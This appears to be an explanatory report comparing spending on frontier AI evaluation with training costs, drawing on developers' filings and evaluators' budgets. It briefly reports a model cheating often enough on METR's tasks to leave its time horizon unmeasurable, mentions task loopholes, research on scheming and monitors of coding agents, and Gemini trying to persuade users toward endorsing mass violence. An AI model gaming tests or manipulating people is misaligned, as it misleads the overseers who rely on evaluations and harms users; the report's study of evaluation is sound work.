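# How Much Is Spent on Evaluating Frontier AI, Compared with Training It and with the Testing That Is Needed

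## What counts as evaluation spending, and what "underfunded" can mean

Evaluating frontier AI means testing the most capable AI models to find out what they can do, how they tend to behave and whether their safeguards work. The companies that train these models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers have tied their own release decisions to capability thresholds, as Dave, Truong and colleagues note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

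People often complain that this testing is chronically underfunded. Whether that is true depends on what counts as testing, what the spending is compared with, and what "underfunded" means. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses a fairly wide definition of testing that also covers a model's potential impacts.

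### What an evaluation involves

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models by automatically asking them hundreds of questions to get a quick picture of their abilities. It also has specialists probe models in depth, which is called red-teaming, and runs human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has published an unusually full account of one kind of test. The test estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

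The work starts with writing tasks, which then need upkeep. When METR (2026) revised its collection in January, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which left it with 228. Typical faults were confusing descriptions, loopholes that let a model score without doing the work, and scoring errors.

METR also has to know how hard each task is for a person, so it pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security professionals to attempt the tasks. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used contractors whose screens and audio were recorded and who earned bonuses for finishing, and for finishing faster than others. About 460 attempts yielded 286 usable results. A long task takes a skilled person at least a working day, and by January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or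 more and had estimated the rest.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next stage, running the evaluation. Staff set up access to the model and connect it to a "scaffold", software that lets it use tools. They adjust the set-up on a small practice set, then launch six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs would in theory take a day, but infrastructure breaks and tasks need fixing. Staff must also look for cheating. Software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers check these. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

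Even the write-up can involve the developer. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its unedited reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

An organisation's testing capacity is the amount of evaluation it can do in a given period, which depends on staff, computing, access and time. Some of these are easier to buy than others. METR cites limited capacity to explain gaps in its coverage. Its results page, last updated in May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published time horizon.

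### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing that the public hears about. They report it in "system cards", documents released with new models, such as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations cited in 75 of these cards and classifies 68% as internal. Outside testing is limited, the same organisations appear repeatedly, and developers fund some of them. The 68% figure counts disclosed tests, and one test may cost a thousand times as much as another, so it doesn't show how spending is divided between internal and outside testing.

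Independent evaluators work outside both the companies and government. One of them, METR, is funded by donations. Government institutes are the remaining group. UK AISI tests leading models before and after release, sometimes with CAISI, the US government's testing centre, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In 2026 the two published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

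The division of labour is less clear than this suggests, because one body may write a test that another runs. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes between tests developed by governments alone, governments working with contractors, grant-funded outside groups, and AI companies. Costs therefore appear in unexpected budgets. METR's January revision also moved its testing onto Inspect, free software that UK AISI built, so British public money now covers part of the cost of tools that METR would otherwise have to pay for itself.

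### The evaluation ratio

The usual way to compare testing with building is the ratio E/T, where E is spending on evaluation and T is spending on building models over the same period. The ratio depends on what one counts in E and in T.

A hypothetical developer releases one model in a year. Its final training run, the single large computation that produces the released model, costs $200 million. Its total R&D compute, which also includes experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, costs $2 billion. The company's total spending that year, including salaries and the cost of serving customers, is $8 billion. Outside organisations spend $2 million testing the model, and the developer spends $38 million testing it in-house.

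| What E includes | T = final training run ($200 million) | T = all R&D compute ($2 billion) | T = total company spending ($8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing only ($2 million) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| Outside and in-house testing ($40 million) | 20% | 2% | 0.5% |

The largest figure is 800 times the smallest, though all six describe the same model and the same tests. Dividing outside spending by the company's total spending makes testing look negligible, while a developer that wanted its testing to look substantial would presumably cite the figure in the bottom left-hand corner.

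The tenfold gap between the final run and R&D compute is realistic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up between about 10% and 23% of R&D compute spending at the three companies they could examine. R&D compute is the better measure of what it takes to develop a model, but it leaves out researchers' pay. In-house evaluation requires a lot of staff time as well as computing, so a fair comparison should include salaries on both sides or on neither. Total company spending is too broad a measure because it includes the cost of running models for customers, which is not part of developing them.

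In-house testing is a further complication because its compute is probably already part of R&D compute. Developers test a model repeatedly while they train it. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of Pythia, a family of small research models with 2,464 saved intermediate versions, where testing every version could cost more than the training did. Engineers use much of this testing to check whether training is going well, and a company may never record it as evaluation.

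### Where the boundary runs

Safety research is the item most often counted in E by mistake. UK AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, but it also researches solutions and awards grants, so that figure is an upper limit on what it spends on testing. Independent evaluators also do work other than testing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, includes research on automated monitoring of AI agents, a study of how much AI speeds up programmers and a forecast of when AI might automate AI research. All of this is relevant to safety, but only part of it is testing a model. Auditing is broader still. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors to examine a company's information security and decision-making, and to interview its staff.

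Tests that double as training material cause larger distortions. Developers now train models on "environments", each of which combines a task, the software for attempting it and a way of scoring the result. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, has an investor's interest in the subject, but its *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* makes the technical point that the same environment can serve for both evaluation and training. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. If the invented developer spent $1 billion on environments and called it evaluation, its ratio of evaluation spending to R&D compute would rise from 2% to 52%. A sensible rule is to count only spending on tasks that the developer holds back from training. Such tasks also make better tests, since a model that has trained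 on the questions gets inflated scores.

Grants and government pledges can cover several years, so only their annual value is comparable with one year of training spending. An evaluator that wins $12 million for three years has $4 million a year to spend, and comparing the full $12 million with one year of training overstates its resources threefold. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, compared national institutes and gave the US figure as a maximum of $10 million authorised for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Even after annualising, it called US funding middling at best.

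*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study concerned mainly with Africa, argues that project grants can pay for excellent single evaluations without sustaining a permanent team that follows models from one update to the next. If so, two evaluators with the same average annual income can have quite different testing capacity, depending on how steady their funding is.

In-kind compute, meaning free model access or computing, is the least visible item. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which developers bill for their models). A theft gives some idea of the scale. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys and, over three weeks, ran up about $600,000 of usage on credits that a developer had donated. METR (2026) said it was slow to notice partly because its own tests use so much, and because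 the free credits had no natural spending limit.

Such gifts may never appear in accounts. Under the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, American nonprofits report donated property as a contribution but leave out donated services, and access to a model over the internet looks more like a service. It is also hard to price, since the list price may be well above the developer's cost of supplying it. If the outside testers in the invented example had also used $3 million of free credits, every figure in the top row of the table would be two and a half times as high.

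### Three meanings of "underfunded"

People who call evaluation underfunded often mean that E/T is low, that is, that spending on evaluation is small compared with spending on training. Bengio and colleagues make a similar comparison for a related subject, society's resilience to AI risks. They compare known spending on resilience with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024 and pledges of $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. They also call resilience spending limited relative to the potential scale of the risks, which is a different claim and needs different evidence.

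The other claim is that spending on evaluation, E, is less than N, the cost of the testing that is needed. Supporting this claim requires a standard for what testing is needed and an estimate of what meeting it would cost. Apollo Research (2024), an independent evaluator, argued in November 2024 that tests typically covered little of what they should, and that no full set of tests yet existed for a high-risk tier in Anthropic's safety policy. Brundage and colleagues take their standard from other industries, and observe that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They propose four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest, and want the leading developers to reach the next level soon.

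An economist would more likely ask whether another dollar would still be worth spending. If B(E) is the value to society of the testing that E pays for, evaluation is underfunded in this sense when one more dollar would add more than a dollar of value, or B′(E) > 1. There are good reasons to expect a market to underfund evaluation in this way. Developers bear only part of the cost of the risks their models create, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Test results also benefit many people who do not pay for them, which is why *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for treating evaluation as a public good and funding it publicly. We can infer from these arguments that spending is probably too low, but not by how much.

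T appears in only one of the three conditions, so a low ratio cannot establish either of the other two. Suppose the price of chips doubles and the invented developer's R&D compute costs $4 billion instead of $2 billion. Its ratio falls from 2% to 1%, but the tests needed are the same. The developer's $40 million is enough if those tests cost $30 million and too little if they cost $100 million, whatever the ratio. A high ratio is just as uninformative. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a set of scientific tests called The Well, on which evaluating one type of model takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each, while training it once takes a single run. That 80-to-1 ratio does not show that scientific models get too much testing.

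The ratio is a poor stand-in for N, because there is no reason why N should be a fixed share of training costs. An evaluator can use a well-made task on dozens of models, however much each cost to train. A defender of the ratio can reply, with some justification, that expensive training produces capable models, which need more testing. METR had to add longer tasks as models improved, and by early 2026 the latest models could already do nearly everything in the enlarged collection.

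Even where testing falls short of what is needed, more money may not help. Brundage and colleagues judge their two highest levels of assurance not yet feasible, so funding audits at those levels would achieve nothing today, although funding research might. Whether money helps depends on the binding constraint, the resource whose shortage limits output however much there is of everything else. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the binding constraint was method. The model cheated so often that METR's estimate of its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. A thousand more runs on the same tasks would not have settled which estimate to believe, but longer tasks with fewer loopholes might have, and an evaluator needs people who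 can write such tasks.

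## What developers' finances show about training and in-house testing

Cost estimates used to cover one AI model at a time. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 estimated the computing cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and of Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for its V3 model. Many readers took this as the full cost of building such a model, although DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

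Those figures are out of date, since developers' spending has grown many times over, and they cover only the final training run. Stock-market filings and investor documents are now better evidence, and they cover all of a company's spending.

### How much computing goes into the final run

Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, needed to know how much each company they examined spent on R&D compute and on the final training runs behind its released models. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024. They had to work out the cost of the final training runs themselves.

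They started from the number of arithmetic operations that each model's training took, known as FLOP, and converted it into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is measured in operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of it that a chip achieves in practice. For most training, Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

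Suppose a model takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train on Nvidia's H800, the chip Denain and Wu assumed, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilisation and $2.25 per chip-hour, training takes about 3.4 million chip-hours and costs $7.6 million. The cost ranges from $3.6 million under the most favourable assumptions to $16.9 million under the least favourable. Because of this spread, Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values and reported the middle of the results. They also allowed for the delay between spending and release by matching each period's spending to models released a quarter later.

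| Company and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The Chinese figures are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, which is probably too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside computing suppliers, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. The article is also inconsistent about utilisation during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts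 at tasks. Its main text gives 5% to 20%, but its appendix gives 1% to 10%, which would make that stage roughly three times as expensive.

The main finding still holds despite these caveats, but they make the exact shares a poor basis for extrapolation. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders' experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. Only OpenAI was at the frontier, and its figure is two years old, so final runs may no longer take a tenth of R&D compute in 2026.

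### What the companies spend now

Anthropic has the best-documented recent finances because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports, in a finding dated 18 November, that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year.

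Compute spending is growing so fast that comparisons between testing and building soon go out of date. An evaluator with a constant $10 million a year would have had a budget equal to 2.3% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2023, but only 0.025% of the third quarter's annual rate of close to $40 billion. Comparing a 2024 testing budget with a 2026 compute bill, or the reverse, gives a ratio that is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

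Some of the recent growth in spending came from higher prices, so the amount of computing grew by less than the spending did. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), which is less than they cost in the third quarter alone. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill was for computing rented under short-term commitments, which cost Anthropic significantly more than its multi-year contracts.

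The bill also includes the cost of running Claude, Anthropic's model, for customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 totaled about $9.7 billion, including roughly $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. That leaves about $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The total comes from projections Anthropic made near the end of the year, so it should be close to the final result.

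The same split can't be applied to 2026. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 60 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving customers in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost $10.2 billion, more than the entire compute bill. Serving must have become cheaper relative to revenue, but it is unclear by how much. If only a third of the bill went on R&D, that would still be about $3.3 billion in three months, or four-fifths of what Anthropic spent on training in all of 2025.

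A broader measure is Anthropic's total R&D expense, which R&D World puts at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. This exceeds the company's whole compute bill for the same six months, so at least $0.8 billion of it, and probably far more, went on salaries and other non-computing expenses. Total R&D expense is therefore the better denominator when the numerator includes evaluators' salaries.

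The company's total spending is even larger. Rijo reports third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which implies operating expenses of about $17.5 billion. That includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

OpenAI's finances are less open. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), the company has put off any stock-market listing until 2027, and outsiders know about its accounts mostly from leaks to journalists. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), relays a Wall Street Journal report of an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, which implies costs of $20.9 billion. Adding back the $2.6 billion of pay in shares that the adjustment leaves out brings the quarter's costs to $23.5 billion.

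How much of this was for building models is unknown. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That averages $12.5 billion a quarter, or about 60% of the adjusted costs, but the $50 billion presumably covers serving ChatGPT's users as well as research.

Two much larger numbers in Anthropic's filing are poor measures of what it spends on development. One is $895.4 billion of commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo says these run over about two decades, an average of about $45 billion a year, which is not far above the current rate. The other is a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that this came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose. The operating loss for the same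 period was $693 million.

### What developers disclose about their own testing

No frontier developer is known to publish what it spends on in-house evaluation. Epoch AI's breakdown of costs at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai has categories for R&D compute, other compute, staff and other expenses, but none for evaluation. OpenAI's reported quarterly figures don't list evaluation separately either. Spending at Google and Meta is even harder to examine, because their accounts cover much larger businesses and don't separate out even the cost of developing models.

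System cards cover in detail which tests a developer ran and how the model scored, but include very little about cost. The closest they come to a budget is an occasional count of hours. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming with partners that included the British and American government institutes. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost $1 million. This figure excludes computing, automated tests and the salaries of the staff who built and ran them, and the partners probably paid for some of the hours.

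Developers' safety frameworks are little help in estimating the cost of testing. These policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, set out which capabilities call for stronger safeguards and how the company will test for those capabilities. They commit the company to testing but don't set a budget for it. A developer could meet the same commitment with a week of automated questions or with months of expert work, which might cost a hundred times as much.

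### What audited accounts can and cannot reveal

Anthropic's public listing should settle several of the uncertainties above, because American companies that sell shares to the public must file audited annual statements. The third-quarter figures in Anthropic's filing are unaudited, as Rijo notes. Audits matter because headline figures in this industry have proved unreliable. In October 2026 OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

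An audit will not reveal the evaluation budget, however, because company accounts group costs into broad functions such as research and development (R&D), sales and administration. An engineer's salary and the computing she uses are R&D expenses whether she is training a model or testing it. If her colleagues test the model again after its release, the company may record that work as a cost of serving customers. The auditor checks that the totals are right and has no reason to ask which runs were tests.

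At best, audited accounts give an upper limit on what a developer spends on in-house evaluation, but the limit is too high to be much use. Anthropic, for example, presumably spent less on in-house evaluation in the first half of 2026 than the $9.74 billion it spent on R&D.

The text of a filing can be more informative than the tables. Anthropic warned investors in its amended filing that it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules, so investors can learn that new obligations may be close, but not what they will cost.

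Such a document is also not a neutral description of a company's priorities. Mowshowitz, a commentator who writes mainly about AI, thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. That would make sense, since investors may not want to hear that a company will sacrifice profit. The readers of a system card, by contrast, mostly want reassurance that testing was thorough, so a developer has reason to make its testing look extensive.

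According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. That duty doesn't set a minimum for spending on safety or testing, or require the company to report such spending.

A developer could produce the figure by labeling its computing jobs by purpose and asking staff to estimate how they divide their time. It would also need a published rule for doubtful cases, above all for environments used in both testing and training. Without the rule, two developers could do identical work and report very different sums. Outside testers who work inside a company would be another doubtful case, because some of their costs may end up in the company's own accounts. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting such testers.

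### The 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a fixed share of resources for safety. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had or how much the team used.

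Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the pledged share of its computing would have shrunk quickly, because the 20% applied only to computing secured by July 2023 and the company's total has grown enormously since then. If the total tripled every year, the pledged amount would have been about 7% of it by mid-2024, 2% by mid-2025 and 0.7% by mid-2026.

The pledge was also for research, of which evaluation was only a part. The team planned to search automatically for bad behaviour in models and to test its own methods by deliberately training misaligned ones, but much of its work was on how to train and supervise models. People who cite the 20% as a figure for evaluation therefore overstate both what OpenAI promised and what it delivered.

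The episode is weak evidence of how much OpenAI spends on testing today. It is stronger evidence that a pledge needs a clear base, a timetable and some way for outsiders to check it, because without these they may be unable to show how far short a company fell.

### How much the missing figure matters

This missing figure affects whether evaluation looks tiny or substantial more than any outside budget does. The table applies hypothetical shares to the two best estimates of frontier developers' R&D compute.

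| Share of R&D compute used for in-house evaluation | OpenAI, 2024 ($5 billion) | Anthropic, 2025 ($4.1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 million | $4 million |
| 1% | $50 million | $41 million |
| 5% | $250 million | $205 million |
| 20% | $1 billion | $820 million |

UK AISI's entire annual funding is £66 million, so doubling it would give the world at most another £66 million a year for evaluation. If the share Anthropic spent on evaluation in 2025 was 5% rather than 1%, the company alone was already spending $164 million more than the lower figure implies. At the rate for the third quarter of 2026, one per cent of Anthropic's compute bill is about $400 million a year, before any salaries.

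It is hard to say which row is nearest the truth, because nothing developers have published rules out either 0.1% or 5%. The share could be low, since asking a finished model a few thousand questions takes very little computing compared with training it. But developers also test many intermediate versions of a model, including models they never release, and tests in which a model works for hours on one task use far more computing than short questions do. The answer could also shift by a row or more depending on whether routine checks during training count as testing.

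The budgets of nonprofits and government institutes leave out developers' in-house testing, which could be the largest part of spending on AI evaluation. These budgets alone therefore can't establish that the world spends a negligible fraction on evaluating AI, though that may be true. A developer's assurance that it invests heavily in testing is also inadequate evidence if it doesn't include a figure.

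However much a developer spends on in-house testing, outsiders have less reason to believe the results than those of outside testing, because the developer chooses the tests, decides which results to publish and loses money if they delay a release. In-house testing may still find as many faults per dollar as outside testing, and often more, because staff have fuller access to the model. The two kinds of spending can be added together to estimate how much testing happens, but they need to be counted separately to show how much of it is independent.

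Cash probably does not limit in-house testing at Anthropic. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Using 1% of its 2025 R&D compute for evaluation would have cost about 0.03% of that reserve. Computing capacity is a more likely limit. A company that is already renting extra machines at short-notice prices must either take capacity for each large test run from its researchers or customers, or rent more at those prices. How much it tests then depends on how its managers rank testing against research experiments and sales.

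## What independent evaluators' accounts show

American nonprofits file a public annual tax return, Form 990. This makes outside evaluators' spending easier to estimate than the cost of developers' in-house testing, although the returns come out late and don't separate evaluation from other work. Expenses are a better guide to annual spending than income, since many grants cover several years.

### METR

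The usual figure for METR's budget, about $8.2 million, comes from its tax return for 2024. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, part of a public database of tax returns, lists spending of $8,234,524 and income of $13,639,155 for that year. Donations made up 99.7% of the income, and METR earned nothing from selling services. About half of the spending, $4.1 million, went on pay.

Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile on a site for grantmakers and grantseekers, gives the same amounts but dates them to 2025, which makes them easy to mistake for newer figures. ProPublica lists no METR return later than the one for 2024.

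METR finished 2024 with $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending. An organisation that lives on donations has to pay its staff between grants, so this balance doesn't mean METR had more money than it could use. In a fundraising post, *FYI*, METR described hiring as its main constraint and said that fundraising limited hiring to some degree. METR also said there that it accepted donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. It now refuses them, according to *Why donate?*, and probably loses some income as a result.

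METR's spending has almost certainly risen since 2024. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) told donors that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. METR has not said how much of that it raised, but donations were enough for it to hire researchers, an experienced chief operating officer and some of its former contractors (*Progress Report March*, 2026).

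METR's largest known award came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*, a machine-written summary of METR's announcement, puts the total at about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND, and METR's share at about $17 million. The summary gives no period for the award, but METR's share would average $5.7 million a year over three years or $3.4 million a year over five. METR pays its expenses out of grants like this one, so adding the award to those expenses would count the same money twice.

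### Epoch AI

Epoch AI writes and runs tests of AI models, but it also tracks data centres, chip sales and the economics of AI. Epoch AI (2026) reported raising $10.3 million in 2025 and spending $5 million, 70% more than it spent in 2024.

That growth implies that Epoch AI spent about $2.9 million in 2024. Its tax return for that year, which Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc* reproduces, lists expenses of $84,231. Both figures can be right, because until early 2025 Epoch AI worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that holds a project's money and reports it in its own accounts. The return covers only the new legal entity, which had barely begun to operate, so relying on it would understate Epoch AI's spending by a factor of about 35.

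Most of Epoch AI's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists these among its recent grants:

| Date listed | Amount | Purpose | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support | Two years |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support | Not stated |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data-centre tracker | Not stated |
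| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing | Not stated |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support | Not stated |

The funder, Good Ventures, gives the two-year period in *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025). It dates the award to February 2025, ten months later than Epoch AI does, so a researcher who took 2024 grants from Epoch AI's list and 2025 grants from Good Ventures' list would count it twice.

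If the October 2026 grant covers one year, it is four and a half times Epoch AI's total spending in 2025. Spread over two years, it comes to $11.4 million a year, and over three, $7.6 million. Those amounts look more plausible for an organisation of this size. However long the grant lasts, most of the money will pay for work in 2027 or later. The $600,000 for computing is small by comparison.

Perhaps a third of Epoch AI's work is evaluation. One of the three priorities in its 2026 plans was building benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and running them on new models. The other two were collecting data and doing research, often for clients. Some of that client work is also evaluation. OpenAI commissioned 50 research-level mathematics problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and xAI and Google DeepMind paid for studies of their models' mathematical ability.

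Epoch AI doesn't publish what these clients paid, but the total was probably modest. The donations it lists for 2025 total $9.96 million. If Epoch AI counted each donation in full on arrival, only about $350,000 of the $10.3 million came from paid work, smaller gifts and one grant whose amount it doesn't give.

### Apollo Research and other groups

Apollo Research has published no comparable total. It too worked under a fiscal sponsor, until it announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026). In one public grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,178,700 for general support, with no stated period. Spread over two years, that would be about $1.1 million a year.

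According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), one team at Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people supervising it, and improves the tests that Apollo runs with frontier developers. Another team is building Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents while they work, and Apollo also has a governance programme. Only the first team's work is mainly about evaluation.

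Apollo has also received money from the AI Safety Fund. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports more than $5 million for 11 grantees, an average of roughly $460,000 each. Apollo's project was to build monitors for scheming, which is related to testing but differs from it because a monitor tracks a system in use.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has a much larger grant. Longterm Wiki (2026) records an award of $28,675,000 over three years from Coefficient Giving, or about $9.6 million a year, to expand its technical research team. The team's remit is broader than evaluation, so the full amount should not be counted as evaluation spending.

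A smaller grant to FAR.AI is easier to classify. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes giving $500,000 for tests of whether models manipulate people, which FAR.AI is developing for a consortium working with the European Union's AI Office. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when asked directly to help with this. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on such topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge has an interest in showing that its grants work, but the case suggests that a small outside team can change what a large company does.

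Founders Pledge also gave $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month series of manipulation tests, and $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard that makes results from different tests comparable. The three grants total $763,000, about two-thirds of what the charity gave to frontier AI projects in that half-year.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is newer. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded it to promote outside audits of AI companies. Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking to cover two years. Spread over two years, the $7.5 million comes to $3.75 million a year. AVERI works mostly on how audits should operate, so little of this money may go to testing models.

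### Commercial evaluators

Companies that sell evaluations need to be considered separately, because the figures reported in the news are usually for investment rather than spending. The best known is LMArena, which runs a website where users compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that LMArena had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

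Neither the $150 million that LMArena raised nor its $1.7 billion valuation is a measure of evaluation spending. Investors paid the $150 million for about 9% of the company. The valuation applies the same price to all the other shares, but nobody paid the remaining $1.55 billion. LMArena can spend the $150 million over many years, and on marketing or new products as well as on testing.

Revenue is a closer measure. LMArena said that by December 2025 customers were using its paid evaluation service at an annual rate of about $30 million, more than three times what METR spent in 2024. Many of those customers are AI developers who want to know which version of a model people prefer. That is evaluation in the broad sense, but it has little to do with whether a model can help someone build a weapon or can evade its overseers. The fees developers pay also count as their own spending on testing,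 even though an outside company does the work.

Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems, and EquiStamp, which runs evaluations under contract, are private companies, so American law doesn't require them to publish their accounts. Neither is known to have published its revenue from evaluation.

It would likewise be wrong to count Apollo's first round of outside investment as money for testing models. The investment was to build products, starting with monitoring. Customers buy Watcher to protect themselves against their own coding agents, and they learn little from it about whether a new frontier model is safe to release. The January announcement also did not give the amount invested.

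### What free computing is worth

METR's cash expenses don't include the free tokens it gets from AI companies. Some developers provide free access only while METR is evaluating a model, but *FYI* mentions several that also provide it continuously for research. METR uses the tokens for engineering too, so only part of their value counts as spending on evaluation.

METR doesn't publish how much it uses. The theft in March 2026 gives a rough idea, because METR was slow to notice $600,000 of extra usage over three weeks, a rate of about $10 million a year. METR's own usage could be well above or below this, so $10 million at list price is only an example.

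The table values the same tokens at the developer's cost using Anthropic's 2025 cost of serving customers, which was 60% of revenue according to Epoch AI's figures. It also includes a cost of 30% of revenue, because serving has since become cheaper.

| Valuation of the free tokens | Value | Value plus METR's 2024 expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | $0 | $8.2 million |
| Developer's cost, 30% of list price | $3 million | $11.2 million |
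| Developer's cost, 60% of list price | $6 million | $14.2 million |
| List price | $10 million | $18.2 million |

Counting developers' gifts at list price more than doubles METR's budget, while counting them at the lowest cost raises it by little over a third. List price is the right measure of what METR would need if developers withdrew their gifts, because it would then pay as an ordinary customer. The developer's cost is a better measure of what society spends on testing. But a developer that is short of chips gives up a sale or an experiment for each test METR runs, so the real cost may still be close to list price.

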